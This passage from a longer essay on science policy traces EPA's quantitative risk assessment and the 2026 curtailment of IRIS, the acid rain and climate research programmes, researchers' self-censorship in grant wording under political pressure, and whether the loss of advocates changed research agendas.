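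Congress had meanwhile asked for a study of how federal agencies assessed risks. A National Research Council committee began work in October 1981 and published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. The report distinguished risk assessment, which uses scientific evidence to estimate harm, from risk management, in which officials decide what to do by weighing that estimate against costs, technology and politics.

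Ruckelshaus returned to EPA a few months later. Goldstein, in *Risk Assessment and the Interface Between Science and Law*, credits his return and the 1983 report with giving the method its major push. Many people suspected that Gorsuch's EPA had bent science for political ends, and Ruckelshaus wanted to win back their trust. In a speech the next February, *Risk in a Free Society*, Ruckelshaus (1984) compared risk data to a "captured spy" who will say anything under enough torture. Separating the assessors from the officials who had to make unpopular decisions would reduce the temptation to distort the data.

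### How the four steps work

Suppose that a factory's solvent gets into a city's drinking water. A full assessment has four steps:

1. Hazard identification: toxicologists decide whether the chemical can cause a particular harm. Here, rats that drank the solvent developed liver tumours.
2. Dose-response assessment: they estimate how the risk changes with the dose. They calculate a potency of 0.05 per mg/kg/day, so at low doses a person's lifetime risk of cancer rises by 0.05 for each milligram per kilogram of body weight taken in daily.
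3. Exposure assessment: they estimate how much people receive. The water contains 0.007 milligrams of solvent per litre, and a 70-kilogram adult drinks two litres a day, so the dose is 0.007 × 2 ÷ 70 = 0.0002 mg/kg/day.
4. Risk characterisation: they combine the results and describe the uncertainty. The lifetime risk is 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, which is 1 in 100,000, or 10 cases in a million people.

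In a city of a million, that is about one extra case of cancer every seven years. Nobody could confirm it by counting patients, because hundreds of thousands of those people will get cancer anyway.

Most of the guesswork is in the second step. Laboratories give animals very high doses, often close to the most they can tolerate, because detecting a small risk would take an enormous number of animals. Several mathematical curves may fit the high-dose results equally well but diverge at the low doses people receive. Ruckelshaus cited a National Academy of Sciences study of the artificial sweetener saccharin. Its estimates of the bladder cancers that daily use would cause over 70 years ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000, a factor of about five million.

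EPA adopted default assumptions to avoid arguing about the curve for every chemical. Its 1986 guidelines used a model in which the risk at low doses is proportional to the dose, unless there was good evidence for another model. EPA also preferred a plausible upper bound to a best guess. The true number would therefore be unlikely to exceed the 10 cases in a million, and could be zero.

### What EPA gained from the method

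The method gave toxicologists steady work, since every assessment required testing animals, measuring exposure and fitting a curve. It also gave EPA a way to set priorities. Ruckelshaus pointed out that thousands of substances are toxic to animals, and that the agency couldn't have tackled them all at once even if it were ten times bigger. Some environmentalists wanted EPA to skip the estimates and remove as much toxic pollution as technology allowed. Ruckelshaus replied that control equipment often just changes a pollutant's form or moves it elsewhere.

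Expected cases of cancer also fitted easily into the cost-benefit analyses that Reagan had ordered. But White House budget officials held up EPA's 1986 guidelines because they thought the defaults exaggerated the risks, and tried to rewrite four of them. EPA got the guidelines published with help from a powerful House committee and the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts. The two sides still disagreed, but they now argued in the same terms.

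### What the number left out

The 1983 committee concentrated on cancer. Congress had asked it about procedures and institutions, not about wider social questions. The method worked best for one chemical causing one disease in an average person, and EPA was slower to address other kinds of harm.

Assessing chemicals one at a time can understate the risk of a mixture. If the city's water contained ten solvents, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000, an assessor might find every one acceptable. Together they would carry a risk of about 1 in 10,000, or more if they strengthened one another's effects. EPA published guidelines for mixtures in 1986, but most of the available tests covered single chemicals. In 1996 Congress told EPA to consider the combined effects of pesticides that do harm in the same way.

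Averages also hide unequal exposure. Suppose that 3,000 people live next to the factory and receive 20 times the average dose. Each has a risk of 1 in 5,000, but together they add less than one expected case to the city's total. Ruckelshaus said in 1984 that EPA had a special responsibility to communities with more than their share of pollution. No president ordered federal agencies to address the problem until 1994.

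Ecological harm is even harder to express in this form. A wetland has no equivalent of a lifetime cancer risk, so somebody must first decide which species or processes matter. EPA issued general guidelines for ecological risk in 1998, 12 years after those for cancer. According to *The Science of Bureaucracy*, David Demortain's history of the method, the 1983 report's framework unravelled as EPA took on ecological restoration and environmental justice, the fair treatment of heavily polluted communities.

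An assessor can't calculate the risk of an untested chemical because its potency hasn't been measured, and it is easy to treat the missing number as zero. The 1983 committee found that the basic problem was incomplete data, according to a later account from the National Academies.

The need for a number could also stop EPA from acting. The Clean Air Act required it to limit hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", which is hard to define for a carcinogen with no known safe dose. For vinyl chloride, EPA tried to require the best available control technology instead, but the Natural Resources Defense Council sued twice to make the agency return to defining safety. The programme almost came to a halt, as Jasanoff recounts, and advocates were partly responsible. In 1990 Congress ordered technology-based controls for 189 pollutants and gave risk assessment a secondary role.

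EPA's laboratories faced the same pressures. In 1992 members of Congress complained that the agency's many legal duties had led it to neglect basic research in favour of short-term work. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Science at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000) supported a roughly equal split between research on particular regulatory problems and "core" research on how environmental systems work. It noted that regulators strongly influenced the research office's budget and priorities, and warned that if scientists served them too closely, they might end up working on past problems instead of preparing for future ones.

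### Jasanoff and the defenders of risk assessment

Jasanoff argues that EPA's method was bound to attract attacks. In ordinary science, researchers build on a successful finding and soon stop asking how it was reached. EPA had to defend its findings in court, so it spelled out each assumption, and each one gave opponents something new to dispute. The agency relied on seven principles for identifying carcinogens when it banned most uses of DDT in 1972. It had 17 by 1975, and in 1985 the White House science office listed 31.

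She also found the 1983 report inconsistent, because it aimed to keep science distinct from policy but accepted that policy considerations inevitably affect how scientists choose between methods.

In Jasanoff's account, EPA could end a dispute when respected outsiders reviewed the evidence. Formaldehyde manufacturers, for example, argued that new studies of how rats absorb the chemical showed it was less dangerous to people at low doses. EPA's advisory board asked for better reasons to reject these studies, and a special panel then agreed with EPA that they were not yet reliable enough to use. But Jasanoff thought outside review worked only for fairly narrow questions about well-studied chemicals. If so, an agency that expects to be sued has good reason to prefer such questions.

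Ruckelshaus had conceded much of this eight years earlier, admitting that values influence risk estimates and that separating assessment from management was harder than he had expected. His remedy was to publish ranges instead of "magic numbers" and explain the assumptions behind them. Jasanoff's history suggests that openness alone would have given opponents more to attack. But Ruckelshaus was right that EPA needed some way to choose among thousands of chemicals, and Jasanoff doesn't offer a better one. The 1990 law was a sensible compromise because it required quick reductions first and used risk estimates to check what remained.

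Quantitative risk assessment narrowed environmental science mainly by replacing broad questions with narrower ones. People who asked whether their neighbourhood was safe received an upper estimate of the cancer risk from one chemical at a time.

### IRIS and its critics

In 1985 EPA created the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database meant to stop its offices from using different toxicity values for the same chemical. IRIS scientists did the first two steps of a risk assessment, and the regulatory offices usually did the other two. EPA made the database public in 1988 and moved the work into its research office in 1996. ProPublica counts more than 500 assessments, which American states and some other countries also use. But Congress never passed a law authorising IRIS.

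Chemical companies thought IRIS was too cautious and too secretive. Government auditors found it slow, and the National Academies once criticised its reports as poorly organised and unclear, though they later found "significant progress". In January 2025 more than 80 industry groups asked EPA to stop relying on IRIS assessments (Lavelle, *Dismantling of EPA's Scientific Arm Fulfills Key Chemical Industry Goal*, 2025). A year later the head of the American Chemistry Council said it was "time to eliminate IRIS once and for all" (Bloomberg Government, *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values*, 2026).

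On 27 April 2026 EPA's deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, gave the industry most of what it wanted. In *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026), he assigned the first two steps to the regulatory offices and told them to review past decisions based on IRIS values. He argued that combining cautious assumptions can produce absurdly low "safe" levels. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that companies use to sterilise medical equipment and that the human body also makes. Critics say the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the body.

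That comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because IRIS estimates the risk that extra exposure adds to whatever the body's own ethylene oxide causes. Such a high potency would still imply that natural levels cause many cancers, which raises a fair question about the estimate. But the two uncertainties that Fotouhi named would change the value by a factor of five at most. ProPublica reported that he had previously represented a company that uses the gas. EPA said he had complied with all ethics rules.

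Fotouhi also argued that these assessments involve policy judgments, which should be made by the people applying each law because they are best placed to do so. Jasanoff and the 1983 committee had also noticed that the assessments involve such judgments. But letting regulators make them brings back the temptation that worried Ruckelshaus, and different offices may again use different values for the same chemical. Aidala and Bursick point out that EPA will still need some way to prevent this.

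A manufacturers' association, NAM, welcomed Fotouhi's memo as closing IRIS, though Fotouhi did not write that it was closed. Former officials called the memo an effective end to IRIS as a central source of assessments (Environmental Protection Network's *Former EPA Officials Warn EPA Directive Will Leave Communities Less Protected* (2026)). By then EPA had reassigned most of the scientists and held back their assessment of PFNA, a long-lasting chemical, which they finished in April 2025. The old assessments remain public, with a disclaimer, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised states to decide whether to keep using them or develop their own values.

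That same April, EPA published its national data on toxic air pollution without estimates of cancer risk, for the first time in nearly 25 years (Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026)). Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists had used the earlier estimates to map 23 sterilisation plants where ethylene oxide raised the risk of cancer, and campaigners used the map to press for tighter limits (Mulkey's *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (2026)). People can still look up how much pollution a plant emits, but they now have to find somebody else to work out the risk, even though EPA knows how to do it.

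### Ten years of research on acid rain

Two other large programmes faced a different accusation, that governments were paying for research to delay action. The first dealt with acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power stations, vehicles and factories turn into acids in the air. In 1980 Congress set up the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year study that cost more than $500 million. For most of that time the Reagan administration opposed new limits on emissions, arguing that scientists did not know enough. Ruckelshaus warned in 1984 that acid rain might become another long fight during which the pollutant stays in the environment.

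NAPAP's scientists found that about 4 per cent of lakes and 8 per cent of streams in sensitive regions were acidic. They also found that acid rain was harming red spruce high in the mountains, but found no general damage to crops or forests. Their 1987 interim report was controversial, partly because its summary used a pH of 5 as the threshold for harm to fish. Less acidic water also harms some species, so this threshold made the problem look smaller.

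The final assessment came too late to shape the main decision. In November 1990, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that required annual sulphur dioxide emissions to fall by 10 million tons from their 1980 level and let power companies trade the right to emit. NAPAP's scientists had briefed officials along the way, but bills with cuts of about that size had been before Congress for years. The larger change was political, as Bush had promised action in his 1988 campaign, and a senator from Maine, where acid rain fell, had replaced one from West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader.

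NAPAP narrowed the scientific dispute mostly by answering questions, and some of its answers were inconvenient for environmentalists. Until the end, it did much less to estimate how much good different emissions cuts would do and at what cost, which was what legislators most needed to know. Its oversight board advised in 1991 that future programmes should put such assessments ahead of research. Later studies found that the law's largest benefit was fewer deaths from breathing fine particles, a danger that had played only a small part in the acid rain debate.

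### Climate research without a climate policy

The US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across federal agencies, was much larger. Its budget passed $1 billion a year in the early 1990s, though some of the money funded existing work under a new label, and a large share went to NASA's satellites. In the Global Change Research Act of 1990, Congress required the programme to produce information that policymakers could readily use, and a scientific assessment at least every four years. Bush, who had accepted limits on the emissions that cause acid rain, preferred more research to limits on greenhouse gases.

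Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, argued in the 1990s that the programme had produced good science but had not met this legal requirement. Its leaders assumed that better climate predictions would lead to better decisions, so they organised the work around prediction. Nobody was responsible for developing and comparing policies, and politicians could point to the research budget as evidence that they were doing something. The spending supports Pielke's view, because research on how people cause and respond to environmental change received only a few per cent of the money.

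Better policy research might not have made much difference, however. By 2010 Congress had detailed estimates of what limits on greenhouse gases would cost, and the Senate still did not vote on the main bill. The programme's assessments and those of international scientists provided much of the evidence for EPA's endangerment finding in 2009. That was a major use of the research, though it came 19 years after the Act.

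The legal mandate gave outsiders some power to keep the work going. The first national assessment came out in 2000, and environmental groups sued when the next was overdue. In 2007 a federal judge ordered the George W. Bush administration to produce one, and it did so in May 2008.

Climate scientists established that people are the main cause of recent warming, which answered one of the programme's central questions. But for years the programme mostly studied how the climate would change instead of what the country should do. Later assessments paid more attention to local damage and ways of adapting. The fifth appeared in 2023, and in April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 authors working on the sixth, although the 1990 Act requires the assessment.

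## Do researchers change their own questions under political pressure?

Governments dismissed climate authors and EPA scientists, and funders redirected some nuclear researchers. Researchers can also change their own work to avoid trouble, even when no one orders them to. They may change the words they use, the topics they study or the conclusions they publish. Only a change of topic narrows a research agenda. A scientist who writes "extreme weather" instead of "climate change" may still do the same study, and one who understates a result has still investigated the question, though both may mislead their readers.

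### Kempner's study of researchers attacked in Congress

The most direct evidence comes from a 2003 dispute over NIH grants. In July Representative Patrick Toomey tried to cancel five grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour, and lost by two votes. In October several Republicans asked the NIH director to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, but a committee staff member mistakenly sent NIH a different list, of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said the list was its own. NIH reviewed the grants, defended them and continued to fund them all.

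Two to three years later the sociologist Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, asked these researchers how the episode had changed their work. She interviewed 30 of them for about an hour each, then sent a survey to all 162 people involved. Of the 82 who replied:

- 51 per cent had removed potentially controversial words from later NIH applications.
- 17 per cent had dropped a study, or decided not to renew one, because they or their administrators thought it had no political chance.
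- 7 per cent had reframed a study to make it less sensitive. One researcher gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples.
- Four people had changed their careers. Two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad and one left academic research.

Kempner writes in the summary that a quarter of the researchers eliminated topics, which combines the 17 per cent with the 7 per cent. Combining them is reasonable if the reframed studies were like the one about married couples, because studying a new population usually means asking a new question.

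Changes in wording were more common and mostly less serious. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one researcher wrote. NIH staff often recommended such changes, and most researchers considered them cosmetic. But one said the staff's advice could amount to "doing a different project".

Most respondents (71 per cent) agreed that the controversy had had a chilling effect, but only 34 per cent thought it had reduced their own chances of getting NIH funding. Kempner attributes the difference to their expectation that self-censorship would protect them. All but eight had already applied to NIH again, because only federal grants were large enough for the projects they wanted to do.

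About 10 per cent said that the attack had strengthened their commitment to finish the research and publicise it. Nearly half had felt some pride at being on the list, though usually mixed with anxiety and anger. Even the defiant researchers censored themselves in some way.

The study has no comparison group, and scientists often drop projects. Kempner counted only changes that people blamed on the controversy, but they were recalling decisions from years before and may have misjudged their own motives. She acknowledges that the study can't establish cause. It is also unclear which way the low response rate biased the results. Some people were eager to complain, while three refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena their answers. Even if none of the 80 who didn't reply had dropped a study, the 14 or so respondents who did would still be almost 9 per cent of the whole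 group. The sample also left out students and junior researchers, who had less to fall back on.

### The word "climate" in grants

Kempner's respondents were named individuals. After Donald Trump took office in 2017, scientists across a much larger field began to worry about using the phrase "climate change". That August, an ecologist published part of an email in which an Energy Department official asked her to remove the phrase from a proposal, Offord reported in *Researchers Advised to Remove Climate Change Language*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, took no official position on wording. But the head of its geosciences directorate called the term "a polarizing icon" and said the agency wanted to avoid provoking "the bear". In *Climate scientists watch their words hoping to stave off funding cuts* (2017), several scientists told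 NPR that his remarks were one reason they avoided the phrase.

NPR also counted the phrase "climate change" in NSF grants. The Daily Free Press, Boston University's student newspaper, reports that NPR found a 40 per cent fall in 2017 and a rise in substitutes such as "extreme weather" and "environmental change".

The fall in Trump's second term was much larger. Grist searched the titles and abstracts of NSF grants and found "climate change" in 889 of those awarded in 2023 but only 148 in 2025. It calls this a drop of 77 per cent, but a fall from 889 to 148 is 83 per cent. The phrase "extreme weather" became more common over the same period.

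These counts can't show how much research stopped. Some of the 741 missing grants probably went ahead under another name, and NSF also approved fewer climate projects. Some scientists may not have applied. The earlier figures may be too high, because researchers had reasons to use the word when the government favoured climate research. One Agriculture Department scientist told Grist that staff had labelled a project on growing plants without soil as climate research to satisfy the Biden administration, though it had little to do with climate. The project lost its funding under Trump because of the label.

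Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, now writes "weather extremes" or "weather variability" in proposals and has seen studies that are obviously about climate change get funded. In late 2024 his team promised NSF to talk to a diverse group of farmers. After Trump took office, NSF asked for "all American farmers" instead, and approved the grant. Austin Becker, who studies ports at the University of Rhode Island, replaced "climate" with "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and never changed back.

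A harder case comes from the Agriculture Department's research service, which in March 2025 told staff to avoid more than 100 words and phrases in agreements and contracts. About a third concerned climate change. Ethan Roberts, a union president there, said scientists studying weather and soybean disease might write about what the disease does under certain conditions rather than how those conditions affect it. If they still grow the plants at several temperatures, only the description has changed. But if they stop varying the temperature because the proposal no longer mentions it, they have dropped the question of how temperature affects the disease.

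A 2018 Union of Concerned Scientists survey of federal scientists suggests that some changed more than their wording. Scientists at several agencies reported leaving out work on climate change without explicit orders, according to *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves*, an opinion article in Scientific American.

### Lists of words for screening grants

In 2025 agencies began to search systematically for suspect words. In early February, NSF staff screened active grants against a list of such words. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists' writing, traces that list to keywords about diversity and related subjects that Republicans on a Senate committee had published before the November 2024 election. The Republicans were in the minority at the time, so their list had no force until the new administration issued its executive orders in January 2025.

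*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) describes several versions of NIH's rules. In March 2025 the agency told staff to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion ("DEI language") even from grants that did not support such activities. A court struck down these directives in June, and in August the Supreme Court left that part of the ruling in place. In December NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms.

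More than a dozen researchers sued over NIH's screening in September 2026, arguing that it violates the First Amendment (Knott 2026, *Researchers Accuse NIH of Viewpoint Discrimination in New Class Action Lawsuit*). One of them, Andrea Rosso, has spent four years studying whether structural racism increases dementia among African Americans, a question that is hard to describe in neutral words. The plaintiffs allege that NIH built its screening list from words common in the grants it terminated in 2025. If so, scientists who study the same subjects can learn what to avoid from those terminations, even if they never see the list.

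BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* describes a search of 17,701 NIH grant abstracts for words that news outlets had reported as sensitive, including "climate change", "disability" and "women". Their frequency fell 51 per cent, from 11.11 per 1,000 words in October 2024 to 5.42 in November. From January 2024 to June 2025 it fell only 25 per cent, so the October figure may have been unusually high, or some of the words may have come back.

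The sudden drop came more than two months before Trump took office, so it is weak evidence of pressure from his administration. Some researchers may have expected trouble after the election, but most would have written their applications months earlier. A different mix of grants at the start of the government's financial year could also explain the drop.

The same team made a better comparison with 1,967 grants that had abstracts in both years. In 2025 the listed words disappeared from these abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. The projects were the same, so a change in the mix of grants can't explain this result. But the comparison doesn't show who made the deletions, and NIH was ordering some of them. *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, a report by the campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation, says that NIH staff now review new and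 existing applications for "misalignment" with the agency's priorities and enforce changes. A researcher who complies with such a demand is not censoring herself in Kempner's sense.

*Science under Threat?* comes closer to isolating self-censorship because it compares economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that do not. Many flagged words have harmless technical meanings ("bias" is a standard term in statistics), so the study separates out the sensitive uses. These fell at the more dependent universities relative to the others, but the overall use of flagged words did not. A comparison with British universities gave similar results. The effect also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, where no grant officer had an obvious reason to demand a change.

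This is good evidence that economists changed their language, though not necessarily their subjects. American economists also published less after 2025 than British ones, especially on sensitive subjects, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that the Americans abandoned topics.

Surveys can ask researchers about their topics directly, but those who reply may not be typical. The American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026) invited tens of thousands of members of scientific societies in ecology, evolution and marine science to describe the effects of federal policy. Almost 1,000 replied, probably fewer than one in 20. They reported chilling effects and censorship of scientific terms, which shows that both happened but not how common they were.

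Avoiding politically sensitive words is becoming a routine part of applying for research funding. Prairie View A&M University gives its researchers a list of reportedly flagged terms with suggested replacements. It also warns that reviewers may object to a replacement that obscures the science or the population under study.

### Do climate scientists understate the danger?

Pressure could also affect what scientists conclude. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) proposed that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. Opponents of climate policy have long accused them of the opposite, exaggerating to win attention and money.

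Brysse and colleagues began by comparing forecasts with events. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures stayed within the panel's range but near the top. Some forecasts were too high, including the IPCC's first report, which predicted more warming than occurred. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons cover only a small fraction of climate predictions.

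They also interviewed scientists about two cases. In February 1992 NASA warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and conservative newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell".

The second case concerned the ice sheets of Antarctica and Greenland. While the IPCC was preparing its 2007 report, satellites showed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than computer models had predicted. The IPCC no longer trusted the models, so it left any future speeding up of the ice out of its main estimate. That estimate was a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, and the IPCC warned about the omission. Other scientists soon published estimates of up to 2 metres.

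Several IPCC authors told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Leaving out a number that nobody could calculate was defensible, but readers who saw only the range would have expected too small a rise in sea level. In 2021 the IPCC put the likely rise under very high emissions at up to about a metre. The authors had answered an easier question, about the contributions they could model, while glaciologists kept studying the harder question of those they could not.

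Brysse and colleagues doubt that politics alone caused such caution. The IPCC draws scientists from around the world, so attacks on climate scientists in the United States can't explain the whole pattern. The theft of emails from British climate scientists in 2009 can't explain it either, because much of the caution came earlier. Brysse and colleagues think the main cause is a professional culture that values restraint, and that political attacks push scientists in the direction they already lean. This is plausible, but if it is right, the effect of the attacks is very hard to measure separately.

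### The warming "pause"

After 1998, an exceptionally hot year, the Earth's average surface temperature rose more slowly for over a decade. Opponents of climate policy said global warming had stopped. Scientists then published many papers on what some of them called a "pause" or "hiatus".

In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argued that scientists had absorbed their opponents' way of describing the problem, even while rebutting them. Lewandowsky, a psychologist, gives two tests for seepage in a summary of the same name on Shaping Tomorrow's World. The scientific community must have adopted language or assumptions from outsiders or a few dissenters, and these must depart from its earlier practice without good reason.

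Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested three psychological causes. Scientists called alarmists may play down a danger to escape the label. They may also think they are in a minority because their opponents get so much publicity. And people generally underestimate how much persuasion affects them.

Their main evidence was a comparison with the 15 or so years up to 2007, when the world warmed unusually fast and the trend was further from the long-term average than it was during the "pause". Yet no similar flood of papers asked whether scientists had underestimated warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that scientists paid more attention to the slow period because people outside science were making so much of it.

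Richard Betts, head of climate impacts at the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, disagreed. He cited 1990s research on short-term variation as evidence that the later work was normal science. King, in *Are climate scientists cowed by sceptics?*, quotes him as saying that British scientists talked about the pause but still discussed the risks of extreme warming. In a comment on *Seeps and SCAMS Part III* (Sou, 2015), a blog post hostile to his argument, Betts added that nobody had traced the words "pause" and "hiatus" to their source. The seepage theory depends on those words having come from outside science.

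In *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Lewandowsky replied that Betts had discussed the wrong years, and quoted papers that treated a brief slowdown as a puzzle for climate science. He also published comments from scientists who recognised the problem. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University suspected that attacks on his public statements had caused him "to water down what I say", which is evidence about how one scientist speaks in public but not about his research.

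The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Lewandowsky and colleagues called research on such fluctuations "a legitimate and fruitful area" but objected to how it was framed. They also accepted that every paper on the pause had supported the reality of human-caused warming. But later in 2015, *Hiatus or Bye-atus?*, by Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, described further work concluding that there had never been a hiatus.

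Eleven climate scientists answered such claims in *Nature Climate Change* in March 2016. Their article, which the blog HotWhopper reproduced, argued that the slowdown in surface warming was real and worth explaining. Two of them, Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, were frequent targets of political attacks and had little reason to help their opponents. The slowdown also offered a chance to learn how oceans take up heat and how well models simulate individual decades.

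The comparison with the earlier period of fast warming suggests that outside criticism affected which fluctuation got the most attention. But it is only one comparison, and governments had meanwhile begun to want forecasts for the next decade or two, which may also explain the attention. Even if Lewandowsky and colleagues are right, political pressure added a question to climate science. Work on that question may have displaced other research, but neither side measured how much.

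### What climate scientists said about their critics

Sharman (2015), in *The impact of controversy on the production of scientific knowledge*, interviewed 63 people in Britain and New Zealand between 2012 and 2014, including 30 climate scientists. She asked the climate scientists whether public critics had affected how they did science. Of the 28 who answered, 19 said no and nine described some effect. But 24 mentioned other effects on themselves or their colleagues. Eighteen had become more cautious, 11 described disruption and six were reluctant to engage with the public.

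Legal challenges could seriously disrupt research. A group of sceptics took New Zealand's climate research institute to court over its temperature record. The institute won, but several scientists spent a great deal of time on its defence.

Some of the effects were useful. Seven scientists said they or their colleagues now paid more attention to communication, two mentioned greater openness, and two said that certain critics had sped up research. One scientist planned new projects to prove that disputed results were correct. Another said that some scientists who had suffered constant bullying came to see standing up for their beliefs as their mission.

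Sharman's results suggest that hostility affected how climate scientists communicated more than what they studied. But the results depend on the scientists' own accounts, and scientists under attack have good reason to insist that their science is unaffected. Sharman herself thinks that separating their science from how they communicate it helps scientists protect their authority. Her interviewees also worked in countries where most people accepted that humans were changing the climate, so they may have felt less pressure than Americans did. Like Betts, she thought the seepage paper lacked convincing evidence of where the disputed words came from.

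### Undone science

The sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess, with Kempner and others, use the term "undone science" for research that nobody has funded or completed but that social movements or other civic groups think worth doing. In one of their examples, chlorine chemistry, environmental groups wanted scientists to consider chlorinated chemicals as a class, while industry and regulators preferred to study them one at a time.

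The idea draws attention to questions that researchers never study, but using it requires judging which of them deserved an answer. Every field leaves most possible studies undone, often because they are dull or impossible. A campaign's list of missing research is a useful place to start, though campaigners may want a study mainly because they expect it to support them.

Researchers also adapt their ideas to funders' interests in ordinary times, and colleagues can have a similar influence without government involvement. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* surveyed professors about ten contested conclusions and found that more conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten. The correlations were modest, from 0.20 to 0.35, and withholding an opinion is different from abandoning a study. But the results show why a gap in the research is not by itself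 evidence of outside political pressure.

Changes in wording make the gaps harder to find. Kempner wanted to know whether NIH was funding less research on sexuality, but she could not find out by searching for keywords, because the researchers had removed them. Reading whole proposals would be more reliable. An investigator could follow the same scientists for several years and compare those whose subjects came under attack with similar scientists whose subjects did not. Rejected applications would be especially valuable, but NIH and NSF publish only the successful ones. Even a complete set would omit projects that scientists never proposed and subjects that graduate students decided to avoid.

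## Did the loss of advocates cause these changes?

In all three cases, advocates lost influence and the research changed, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other. The causal claim is that the research would have kept more of its money, posts or questions if the advocates had kept their influence and everything else had been the same. The strong version is that the loss of advocates started the decline. A weaker version is that something else started it, and the advocates no longer had enough influence to stop or reverse it.

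If the strong form is right, research should shrink after the advocates lose, not before. Other explanations predict different timing:

- If the danger came to look smaller, research should shrink soon after reassuring evidence appears, in every country whose scientists accept it.
- If the world changed, as it did at the end of the Cold War, research should shrink around the time of the change, however active the campaigners are.
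- If opponents gained power, cuts should follow elections, even while advocates are attracting new members.
- If the field matured, questions should disappear one at a time as researchers answer them, under friendly and hostile governments alike.

### What the dates show

For recombinant DNA, the dates suggest that risk research declined because the danger came to seem smaller. Specialists at Falmouth gave a reassuring assessment of *E. coli* K-12 in June 1977, three months before Senator Kennedy put off his bill and more than a year before the last House bill failed. Their assessment probably weakened both the campaign and the case for further research. In April 1979, after the bills had failed, NIH proposed a wider programme of risk experiments, which is hard to explain if losing the campaign had started the decline.

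However, politics had already influenced the evidence. In 1976, NIH's virologists chose a weakened strain for their experiments, partly because they worried about the political effect of using a tougher one. The critics were strong that year, when Cambridge stopped some of Harvard's research. One of the hardest safety questions was therefore dropped while the critics had influence, perhaps because of that influence.

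Arms control research also grew while its political advocates were losing influence, contrary to the strong form of the claim. Gorbachev opened Soviet test sites to scientists just as the freeze campaign was fading. The sociologist David Meyer observes that experts handle nuclear weapons policy most of the time, while activists try without much success to interest the public.

Funding is harder to interpret. The number of foundations making grants in international security was already falling before the Cold War ended, so fading public attention may have led some funders to leave the field. The number fell by about 12 per cent a year from 1988 to 1994, compared with 7 or 8 per cent a year over the previous four years. With only three counts, it is impossible to tell when the decline sped up.

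Environmental research lost money mainly after elections. Reagan's cuts came while environmental groups were gaining members, so a shortage of advocates can't have caused them. Advocates mattered more to what happened after the cuts, because their allies controlled House committees when Anne Gorsuch ran the EPA but not in 2025, when the administration set about closing the agency's Office of Research and Development (ORD).

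The slow decline in ORD's purchasing power between 1999 and 2017 is the best evidence for the weaker form of the claim. No single election explains it, and advocates did not get the money restored.

Some questions, such as whether K-12 was dangerous, disappeared because scientists had answered them. But EPA concentrated on the cancer risk of one chemical at a time because regulators needed numbers they could defend in court. It adopted that approach between 1983 and 1986, when scientists had not yet answered questions about mixtures and unequal exposure. Weak advocacy doesn't explain the choice either, because environmental advocates had just helped to force Gorsuch out.

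### Britain had the rules that Congress rejected

Britain offers a partial test, because it adopted regulations on genetic manipulation in 1978, the year the American bills failed. It had set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in 1976 to advise on the hazards. The group's terms of reference, in Hansard (1976), the official record of Parliament, included "a continuing assessment of risks and precautions". The government also planned to appoint employee representatives to the group.

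Britain did not keep strict controls for longer than the United States, which suggests that the failure of the bills did not cause the American relaxation. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters recalls that several industrialised countries relaxed their policies roughly in parallel. In Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*, the education minister Peter Brooke announced that the government would abolish GMAG after its members' terms ended in February 1984. One reason was a growing consensus among experts that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared".

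This makes it unlikely that a federal law would have kept the American restrictions in place. It doesn't prove that scientific evidence was the only cause, because both countries also had companies and scientists eager to use the technique. Wright, who compared the two countries in detail, thinks these interests brought the controls down in both.

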